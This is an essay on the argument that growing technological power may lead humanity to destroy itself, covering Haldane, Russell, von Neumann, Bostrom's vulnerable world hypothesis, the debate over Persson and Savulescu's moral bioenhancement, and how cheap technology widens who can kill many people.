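# Could growing technological power lead a fallible humanity to destroy itself?

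## What the argument says and where it comes from

Scientists and philosophers have argued for about a century that humanity may destroy itself with its own inventions. Knowledge of nature accumulates, they argue, and the harm that people can do grows with it, but good sense in using that knowledge grows slowly, if at all. If the gap keeps widening, people may one day make something they cannot survive. Early versions of the argument were made with the First World War fresh in mind, and later ones were about nuclear weapons and, more recently, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

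Set out in steps, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Destructive power grows with knowledge. The more people understand about nature, the more harm a state, a group or a single person is able to do.
2. Judgement, self-restraint and institutions improve more slowly than destructive power does.
3. Some harms are irreversible. A large enough disaster leaves nobody to learn from it, or leaves survivors who cannot rebuild.
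4. Nobody can un-invent anything. Once people know how to do a dangerous thing, the knowledge stays within reach.
5. So the chance that humanity destroys itself rises as technology advances.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. They cover what people could do and how well they restrain themselves, but the chance of disaster also depends on what people stand to gain from causing one and how good their defences are. Knowledge improves defences too. The science behind biological weapons, for example, is also the science behind vaccines. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, for at least some technologies, protection lags behind destruction for long enough to matter, and general observations about human folly cannot settle whether that is true.

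The premise about judgement can hold even if people are growing wiser and their institutions sounder, as long as they are improving too slowly. It also combines two problems that can occur separately, bad character and weak institutions. Decent people may be unable to enforce an agreement among themselves, and reckless people may take control of well-designed institutions. Writers differ a good deal over which to blame. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for instance, mainly blame human moral psychology.

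Irreversibility matters because people have mostly learned to handle dangerous inventions through accidents. When boilers burst and aircraft crashed, engineers changed the designs. This method causes harm, but it works as long as people survive to learn from the accident. People can also give up a tool that turns out badly, but they cannot erase the knowledge of how to make it. After a government dismantles a weapon, physicists still know how it works.

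### Three meanings of a "last" technology

"Humanity's last technology" can mean three things. The simplest is a technology that kills all humans, leaving nobody to invent another. The argument from growing power is mainly about this case.

A technology could also leave its makers alive but unable to advance any further. Survivors of a great war might lack the materials or skills to rebuild, or a government with perfect means of control might permanently forbid research. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a complete halt to technological development "permanent stagnation". He counts it, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe, although it need not kill anyone.

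The remaining possibility is a machine that does all later inventing itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Invention would continue without them, and the result could be very good or very bad for them, so Good's claim does not by itself show that humanity is in danger.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and devastation

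The word "destroy" can also mean several things. *Human extinction* means that no people are left. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. *Civilizational devastation* is less severe. Bostrom's definition, which he made for his own purposes, covers any disaster that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade, or does at least as much harm in some other way.

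The bar is comparatively low but still high in absolute terms. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

Still, a disaster that only just met the definition would leave about seven billion people alive, roughly as many as there were in 2011. Showing that a technology will probably bring devastation is therefore not enough to show that it will bring extinction. That requires a further argument that the damage would continue until nobody was left. For an existential catastrophe short of extinction, the further argument must be that the survivors would never recover. Conversely, a permanent tyranny might deprive humanity of most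 of its future without a billion deaths or any fall in output. A nuclear war would also be terrible even if the species survived it.

Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when drastic remedies are justified. He suggests that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He therefore didn't need to show that humanity faced extinction. But he concedes that the case for thinking technology a greater danger than nature is less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe, because nature can also kill people in very large numbers.

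### A century of versions

In February 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper, *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. He began with two memories of the First World War. One was of a battle in 1915, in which the smoke of the explosions dwarfed the men. The other was of three Europeans in India looking up at a new star, and he wondered whether they had been watching an inhabited world destroyed by an experiment with radioactivity. Later in the paper he doubted that radioactivity would ever be much use commercially. He also reported the complaint that "man armed with science is like a baby armed with a box of matches" (Haldane, 1923).

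Haldane argued that people become more restrained as their power grows. Idealists had begged for an end to war for centuries without success, whereas chemists and engineers had made war so terrible that governments set up the League of Nations. He conceded that another world war might ruin the chance of organizing the whole planet, and that mankind would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another, but this did not trouble him much. His reply works only if the harm is reversible, since people must survive to take the next opportunity. He was also hopeful only if mankind "can adjust its morality to its powers".

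Bertrand Russell argued in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that science threatened to destroy civilization. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when they are allowed to because they have inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to get. People have inherited instincts of power and rivalry, and science has suddenly made those instincts far easier to indulge without giving people more self-control or kindliness. Russell saw hope only in a world government, which he expected a single power, perhaps the United States, to impose by force, and he was not sure that even this would be better than collapse. He could hardly have doubted it if collapse meant extinction, so his argument is about a collapse of civilization that humanity survives.

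The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, put much less of the blame on human nature in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He wrote that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors" and traced it to the size of the Earth. Because people can only react so fast, faster machines had made large undertakings larger rather than much shorter, and each advance spread its effects over a wider area. The world could absorb the strain as long as there was new territory to spread into and ever larger political units to manage it, but by the middle of the twentieth century the room to expand was running out.

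Von Neumann also did not think that anyone could separate the dangerous inventions from the rest. In a passage that the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted in *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), he argues that the techniques that create the danger are useful or closely related to useful ones, and that the more useful they are, the more they can unsettle the world. Some of his forecasts were poor, such as deliberate control of the climate within a few decades and the possibility that energy would by then be free, but his point about a finite planet does not depend on them. He was also less gloomy than his title suggests. In the closing lines, which appear in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he writes that the human species seems to have "a congenital ability to come through" such tests.

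Later writers kept most of the argument but applied it to other technologies. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase "technological adolescence" for the stage at which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but may lack the maturity to refrain. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, in an article for *Wired* magazine, shifted the worry from states to individuals with access to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that present civilization would survive the century at no better than even. His estimate was a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it referred to the survival of civilization, not to human extinction.

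Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) starts from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it got through its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that builds the technology he is warning about. He thinks AI is about to give people "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether their social and political systems are mature enough for it. He also says that the belief in inevitable doom is false, and that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

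### The vulnerable world hypothesis

These writers mostly didn't specify what would have to be true of the world for them to be right, but Bostrom tried to. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, where people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. The balls so far have been mostly white. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because they have taken no particular care.

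To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom returns to 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had been different, and that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery.

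Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes" and works through what Szilard could do in it. Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are on their way to it. Few of them will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. He persuades Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt, much as they did in reality. Even if Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics, the many physicists forced out of the field will try to guess the reason. Some will guess right, and some of those will tell their friends. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret on principle, and scientists abroad will discover it for themselves.

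In the optimistic version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate glass and batteries and to enforce the ban with informers, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what remains. Even then, people would remember or rediscover the method, and the danwould return as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators. Easy nukes might therefore be a last technology of the stagnant kind, because survivors would face the same bomb each time they regained electricity.

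The story shows that people had little to do with nuclear bombs being hard to make, though it does not show that any such technology exists. Nobody in 1933 knew how the physics would turn out, and nobody chose it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no other kind of group has ever had one. Bostrom gives part of the credit to treaties and efforts against proliferation. But the people enforcing those treaties had a scarce material to track, and in the world of easy nukes they would have had to track something as common as window glass.

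Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is more guarded. It holds that if people keep developing technology, they will sooner or later acquire capabilities that are extremely likely to bring civilizational devastation, unless they "sufficiently" leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. These capabilities need not come from a single device, and his use of "technology" includes scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies. The hypothesis also leaves the timing open. The danger could stay low for centuries and then jump with one discovery, whereas in the simple five-step argument it rises as knowledge grows.

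Bostrom describes the present world order as a semi-anarchic default condition with three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to act together, especially when vital security interests are at stake. The third is a wide variety of motives. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

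Scholars of international relations already use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. The semi-anarchic condition also includes states' incomplete control over individuals. States forbid murder, but people still commit it, and a society can survive this because one murderer can do only limited harm.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident, on the available evidence, that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time, and a vulnerability can close again when somebody finds an affordable protection. This caution makes the hypothesis harder to test. It specifies no date, and how far a civilization must go to exit "sufficiently" depends on the technology in question, so another century of survival would not refute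 it.

This version differs most from Russell's in how little has to be wrong with people. They need not become crueller or more foolish than they are now. Where devastation takes a government, or millions of small contributions, ordinary motives may be enough, such as fear of an enemy's first strike or the wish to save money. Where a single person can cause mass destruction, the size of the population matters more than its average character. Bostrom argues that some small fraction of people would choose any action, however imprudent or immoral, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying technology and could not be deterred. That figure is a guess, but in a population of over eight billion it comes to more than 8,000 people.

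Better character would help less than one might hope, for a related reason. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with some future technology. Suppose the number lies between one and 8,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one, ten, a hundred and a thousand are all about equally likely. Reducing the number of such people from 8,000 to 4,000 then averts disaster only if the number required lies between those two figures, which has about an 8 per cent chance. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent. He is more hopeful about governments. When only a handful of states have the means of destruction, a more peaceable attitude in even a few of them could help a great deal, and two rivals afraid of each other's first strike would be much safer if they felt about each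 other roughly as Finland and Sweden do.

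## Whether human morality has kept pace with human power

Bostrom largely takes human motives as given, while Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that evolution shaped human morality for a way of life that has mostly disappeared. They first made this *mismatch argument* in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and expanded it into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

According to *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), people spent most of the last 150,000 years in groups of no more than about 150, with simple tools. They could hurt only those nearby, so a morality that stopped members of the group from hurting one another was good enough. Today people's actions can affect other continents and later centuries, but Savulescu and Persson think human moral dispositions have hardly changed.

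In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu warned about drugs and genetic changes that might make people cleverer. They argued that great harm is much easier to cause than an equally great benefit. Scientific progress gives small groups, and even individuals, the means to kill millions, and cleverer scientists would speed up that progress. Unless moral improvement reaches nearly everyone, a few people among billions will be wicked enough to use those means. Improvement on that scale is not yet possible and is unlikely to be soon. Until it is, they concluded, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse.

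The words "in one respect" allow that the benefits of science may outweigh the danger. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) report a stronger claim from their later work, where they speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, when states acquired weapons that could end life on Earth, and that this will remain so as long as people cannot handle such weapons responsibly.

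Savulescu and Persson fear what they call *ultimate harm*, an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. This includes all worthwhile life, so in one way it is a higher bar than human extinction. If humans died out but whales went on living good lives, that would be an existential catastrophe but not ultimate harm. Climate change, which they discuss at length, is unlikely to meet the definition by itself. They connect it to ultimate harm through war, because scarcer resources make wars more likely and states would fight them with the weapons they already have.

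In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2015), the two philosophers restated four claims that support the argument. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them. People care most about the near future and about those close to them. Their concern barely grows with the number of victims. They also feel less responsible for harms they fail to prevent, or cause together with many others, than for harms they cause alone.

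### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. In 2008 they had used the example of the Virginia Tech shootings, in which a student killed 32 people within minutes. They claimed that it is almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly.

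In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist Harris (2010) called this "manifestly absurd". Somebody who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save more people than that. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on an aircraft carrying 290 people. Harris also cited smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination eradicated it, so the number of lives saved keeps growing.

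Persson and Savulescu replied that a killer can act on an ordinary day, whereas a rescuer has to find lives already in danger and be in a position to save them. The final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which can be brought down by removing one card but stays up only if nearly all the cards stay in place. A killer takes away everything good that a person's future would have held, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that future depends on. Somebody could therefore cause ultimate harm, but nobody could provide an ultimate benefit, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

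Persson and Savulescu seem right about how often people have the opportunity to do harm, but survival depends on how often people take it and what stops them. They mention that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Societies have lived with millions of drivers who could kill someone at any moment. The ease of doing harm threatens civilization when even one misuse is too many, or when the restraints that work on drivers don't work on the people who could do the harm.

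*On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024), the latest version of the argument, puts less weight on wicked people. The philosopher William MacAskill is hopeful about the far future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that people do harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake, and that in complicated systems a mistake can make things worse in many more ways than it can make them better. They add that people may also need cognitive enhancement to predict the consequences of their actions more accurately. In 2008 they had treated cognitive enhancement mainly as a source of danger.

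### Evidence about the biases

A well-known experiment supports the claim that large numbers do little to move people. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), gave each participant five one-dollar bills for filling in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some to charity. Participants who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read about both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced sympathy for the girl.

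The result has not held up well. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the published studies in 2016, they found a very small average correlation of about 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated parts of the original work with about 1,000 people and found no difference between the girl and the statistics. However, they asked about hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money. They suggested that people are insensitive to the number of victims.

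That reading would fit Persson and Savulescu's argument just as well. But a gift of two dollars buys the same amount of food whether the appeal mentions one child or millions, so a person who gives the same in both cases has not obviously made a mistake. We can learn little from these experiments about how a voter or a minister would weigh a billion deaths against a million, which is a different kind of judgment.

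The evidence on omissions is stronger. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked 57 students about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one ending, he recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player keeps quiet. The intention and the result are the same, but about two-thirds of the students judged the recommendation worse. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants again rated the harmful act more immoral than the harmful silence, by a little under half a standard deviation.

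So the tendency is real, at least in judgements about individuals. But it may not be a bias, since many philosophers think that doing harm really is worse than allowing it. Neither experiment shows that the tendency is inherited rather than learned, and the case for changing people's biology depends heavily on its being inherited.

### Drugs for better motives

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is *moral enhancement* by biomedical means, such as drugs, genetic selection or engineering, and devices that affect the brain. They want it to supplement moral education, which they think has achieved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with technology. They would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think biology influences both, partly because identical twins have strikingly similar senses of justice. They also believe that women are on average more altruistic than men,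 and conclude that biomedical methods could improve men in general by making them more like women, or like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression.

They held in 2008 that if a safe and effective moral enhancement were developed, it should be compulsory, since the people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, their more recent work moves away from that position. They were never very confident about the science, and wrote in the 2008 paper that treatment was possible in practice "only to a very small extent". A resemblance between twins suggests at most that genes influence a trait, and does not identify a target for a drug.

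The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), had men play a game in which an investor could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger then decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin, 45 per cent sent everything they had, against 21 per cent of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck, Ernst Fehr (one of the original researchers) and colleagues published a replication with 677 participants, which found no overall effect of oxytocin on trust.

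Even if oxytocin does work, it may make people favour their own group more. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) reported that men who had inhaled it became more generous towards their own group and also readier to strike defensively at a rival group. Those experiments were small too, and other researchers have often failed to confirm effects of inhaled oxytocin. But Persson and Savulescu worry that people already care too much about their own group, and a drug that made them care even more would make matters worse.

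Another candidate is citalopram, an antidepressant. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a single dose and found that they became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, in stories where the killing was personal and vivid. They also became less likely to reject unfair offers of money. Rejecting an offer costs the other player money, so both changes suggest that the volunteers became more averse to harming people themselves. That fits poorly with the programme's aim of making people feel more responsible for harms they merely allow, though some would call it an improvement. The drug also made the volunteers more willing to accept unfairness, although half of the programme's purpose is to strengthen people's sense of justice.

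These results fit a worry that the philosopher Nicholas Agar raises in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015). He accepts that a treatment could in principle give everybody the outlook of a committed environmental campaigner. But he doubts that any pill will directly produce better moral judgements, and he thinks that attempts to greatly improve motives by biomedical means would almost inevitably make people morally worse by unbalancing their moral thinking. Some writers have recently turned to psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) is a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about them and contains no trial results. Nobody has yet shown that any drug makes people lastingly and reliably better in the ways the mismatch argument requires.

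### Objections to the cure

A drug or genetic treatment for character would itself be a product of science. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu have therefore created a dilemma for themselves. If science continues, it gives wicked people better weapons, but if it slows down, nobody will discover the treatment that is supposed to save everyone.

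Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and that many others live with disease, disability and failing crops. Without faster science, people may also fail to solve climate change in time, so holding back could itself threaten survival.

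Persson and Savulescu answer the same charge from Harris by saying that they want faster science, with some of it directed at moral enhancement. That makes their position consistent but gives up much of the practical point of the 2008 paper. If cleverer scientists would develop both weapons and moral enhancement sooner, the outcome depends on which arrives first, and general claims about human nature don't settle that. Gordon and Ragonese raise the same difficulty in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), arguing that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral enhancement.

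Harris is mainly concerned about freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that an action is good only if the person could have done otherwise, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would abolish virtue along with vice. He says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, and hopes he would have the courage to choose accordingly.

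Persson and Savulescu argue that a treatment that makes people do what they think is right more often would not take away their freedom. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, the treatment can determine their actions and leave them free. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, the treatment can't fully determine it either, so they stay free. In both cases, the treated person acts for the same reasons as a naturally good person does now.

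This works fairly well for a treatment that strengthens motives a person already approves of, because a good upbringing does much the same. It works less well for Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine", an imaginary computer that would predict people's decisions and block any decision to commit an atrocity. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the machine on other grounds, arguing that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether something that denies people the choice to try to be good can count as moral enhancement. The machine is closer to perfect policing than to better character, so the usual arguments about how much liberty people should give up for safety apply.

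Another, stronger objection from Harris to the remedy is that incompetent people can also cause disasters, and making them kinder would not make them competent. He quotes Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accept this and say they claimed only that moral improvement was necessary, not sufficient. But if mistakes cause as much of the danger as malice does, eliminating malice would still leave much of the danger.

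In *An Unfit Future*, the philosopher Coyne (2018) doubts that moral enhancement would resolve the ecological crisis, even if it is feasible. He draws on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who saw modern technology as a process with its own momentum rather than a set of tools that good people use well and bad people misuse. For example, the chance that somebody will use a nuclear weapon depends on the military system around it. Shoppers contribute to pollution from factories and ships, and to landfill sites they never see, without misusing anything.

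Coyne is right that kinder shoppers would still have to buy food from the same shops. Persson and Savulescu can reply that kinder voters would be more willing to pay for different power stations and transport, so motives would still matter, but only through politics. Coyne also objects on principle to changing people without their consent. Persson and Savulescu think that people who received the treatment as children would be unlikely to regret it, since they might otherwise have become criminals. Coyne calls this speculation outlandish.

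Another objection is about who would run the programme. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) argues that if people are as bad as the argument assumes, any policy they design before the treatment will share their defects. Yet treating people before anyone has settled on a policy seems reckless. Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem and admit that it is serious. They say only that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into moral enhancement.

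The problem need not be fatal. Flawed people have written good constitutions, and people who had become slightly better could design the next step. But somebody has to judge whether each step was an improvement, and a government might well decide that making people more obedient was one.

### Wider concern without new biology

People have changed a great deal morally without drugs. Harris points out that education, public disapproval and law have sharply reduced racism over the last hundred years. Attitudes can also change quickly. In Gallup polls, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Genes cannot have changed much in that time. People don't always act in line with what they tell pollsters, but a shift of 90 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

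The psychologist Steven Pinker described many such changes in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), including the abolition of slavery and judicial torture and the campaigns for the rights of women, children, gay people and animals. He attributes them to effective states, trade, literacy and the habit of reasoning about other people's interests. This part of his case does not depend on his disputed statistics on war.

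In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that evolution left people with a tendency to shut out strangers, but think the tendency is conditional. It is strong when people face signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food, and much weaker when life is secure. Rich and well-governed societies can therefore extend concern to strangers and even to animals, although their people have the same biology as those who commit massacres elsewhere.

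Persson and Savulescu suspect that opposition to racism is often a façade, and they cite the killings in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts such relapses when security breaks down, so these cases don't favor either side. But their theory also implies that a great famine or war would bring back the conditions that make people hostile to outsiders, just when survivors most needed to cooperate.

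Savulescu and Persson also doubt that democracy can make up for the biases. They discuss the *jury theorem*, under which a large group can be much more reliable than its members. If 10,000 voters judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 49 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. They think short-sightedness and partiality make voters less than 50 per cent likely to be right on climate policy. They may be right, but a list of biases does not establish this, and a difference of two percentage points is enough to reverse the result when voters are independent.

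Moral progress shows that evolved psychology does not fix how far people can extend their concern, and that culture can change much faster than genes, but it does not show that culture is changing fast enough. People not yet born, like animals, cannot protest or vote, and most societies still treat animals badly. Persson and Savulescu say that morality has fallen behind technology, but there is no common unit for measuring the two. One can still ask whether people have enough restraint to avoid a particular danger, and the answer may be different for a war between two governments than for an attack by one person.

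### How much a better population would help

Even if a treatment or much better schooling halved the number of people in the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom estimates that the risk from individuals would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction would be this small because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilization.

Halving a group removes a smaller share of the risk when the group is larger. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude up to the size of the group, halving a group of 8,000 removes about 8 per cent of the risk, while halving a group of a million removes about 5 per cent. Halving the risk would require reducing the 8,000 to about 90, because the number needed is as likely to be below 90 as above it.

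These figures depend on treating every order of magnitude as equally likely. Bostrom defends a similar assumption because nobody knows how destructive a future invention would be. If a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it would be about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. But if people knew that an attack needed 600 willing participants, cutting the number willing from 1,000 to 500 would prevent it. Bostrom also leaves out indirect effects. A kinder population might notice and help more people before they turned to mass murder, or report more of them to the police.

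Bostrom finds a similar limit for harms that many people cause together. In his example, an action saves each person who takes it a fixed share of yearly income, but ruins civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, they would avert disaster only if the saving lay between 1 and 2 per cent. This bears directly on climate change, but the example assumes that each person decides alone. People who would not give up 2 per cent of their income while their neighbours gave up nothing might still vote for a law that made everyone pay.

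Character matters more when only a few people can use a dangerous technology. A new invention may at first need scarce equipment and expert knowledge, so for several years only specialists in one kind of laboratory could misuse it. Bostrom suggests that screening applicants to such laboratories more closely could noticeably reduce the risk during those years and give others time to prepare before the technology became easy enough for anyone to use.

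## How a few people could use widely available technology to kill many

Most people who want to kill a large number of others are currently unable to, and nearly everyone who is able to has no wish to. When a technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, more people have the means to kill on that scale, and the chance rises that one of them also wants to, even if nobody's character has changed.

Bostrom guesses that one person in a million would be willing to kill many others. That is 8,000 people among eight billion, but they are all dangerous only if everyone has the means. If only 10,000 specialists have the means, and they are as likely to be willing as anyone else, the expected number of willing specialists is 0.01, so the chance that there is at least one is about 1 per cent. If a million people have the means, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per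 cent. If ten million do, there is nearly certain to be at least one.

Nobody has measured how many people are willing to kill many others. Airline pilots provide a rough check, since any of them could kill hundreds. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013 and a Germanwings flight in 2015, killing 33 and 150 people including themselves. The world has a few hundred thousand airline pilots, so two cases come to several per million, in a profession that screens its members. One in a million is therefore not an absurd guess. But both crashes look like suicides that also killed the passengers, and the wish to destroy a city may be much rarer.

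### Weapons that need only knowledge

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the number of people with the means to kill many was about to grow very quickly. In Wired (2000) he wrote that nuclear weapons had required practically unobtainable materials and information that governments protected, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need no large facilities or rare materials. Knowledge would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The products might also copy themselves, so an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could keep spreading after a single release.

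Joy was reminded of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Joy thought the world was lucky that he had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. Genetics has come closer to what he described, because reading and making DNA have become much cheaper. But he was too quick to say that knowledge is enough, at least if he meant written knowledge. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades. They leave out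 the skill that biologists acquire through practice, repeated failure and a good teacher. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately from one container to another can take a student more than 50 attempts.

### How easy an attack is and how much it destroys

Bostrom says the world has a *Type-1 vulnerability* if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilization with it, as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. The "easy nukes" in his thought experiment are one example.

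A weapon that is harder to make can still threaten civilization if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. He then imagines that the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. This would be a Type-1 vulnerability, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

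Civilizational devastation, in the sense of killing 15 per cent of humanity, means about 1.2 billion deaths. If each successful attack killed a million people, 1,200 of the 8,000 willing people, or roughly one in seven, would have to succeed. If each killed 100 million, 12 successes would be enough. If a single attack could kill 1.2 billion and all 8,000 people tried, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even if each attempt had a 99.9 per cent chance of failing.

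Many smaller attacks would also give people time to respond. Bostrom notes that the first attack would give everybody the idea, which would encourage imitators, but it would alarm governments too. An attack that killed billions at once would come without that warning.

Most fears about biological attacks involve far fewer deaths than Bostrom's definition requires. Amodei writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". A million deaths from one attack would be unprecedented in terrorism, but that is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's number. Amodei also mentions a more extreme possibility, *mirror life*, which means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 thought that somebody could plausibly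 create them within one to a few decades. Both their creation and their effects remain very uncertain.

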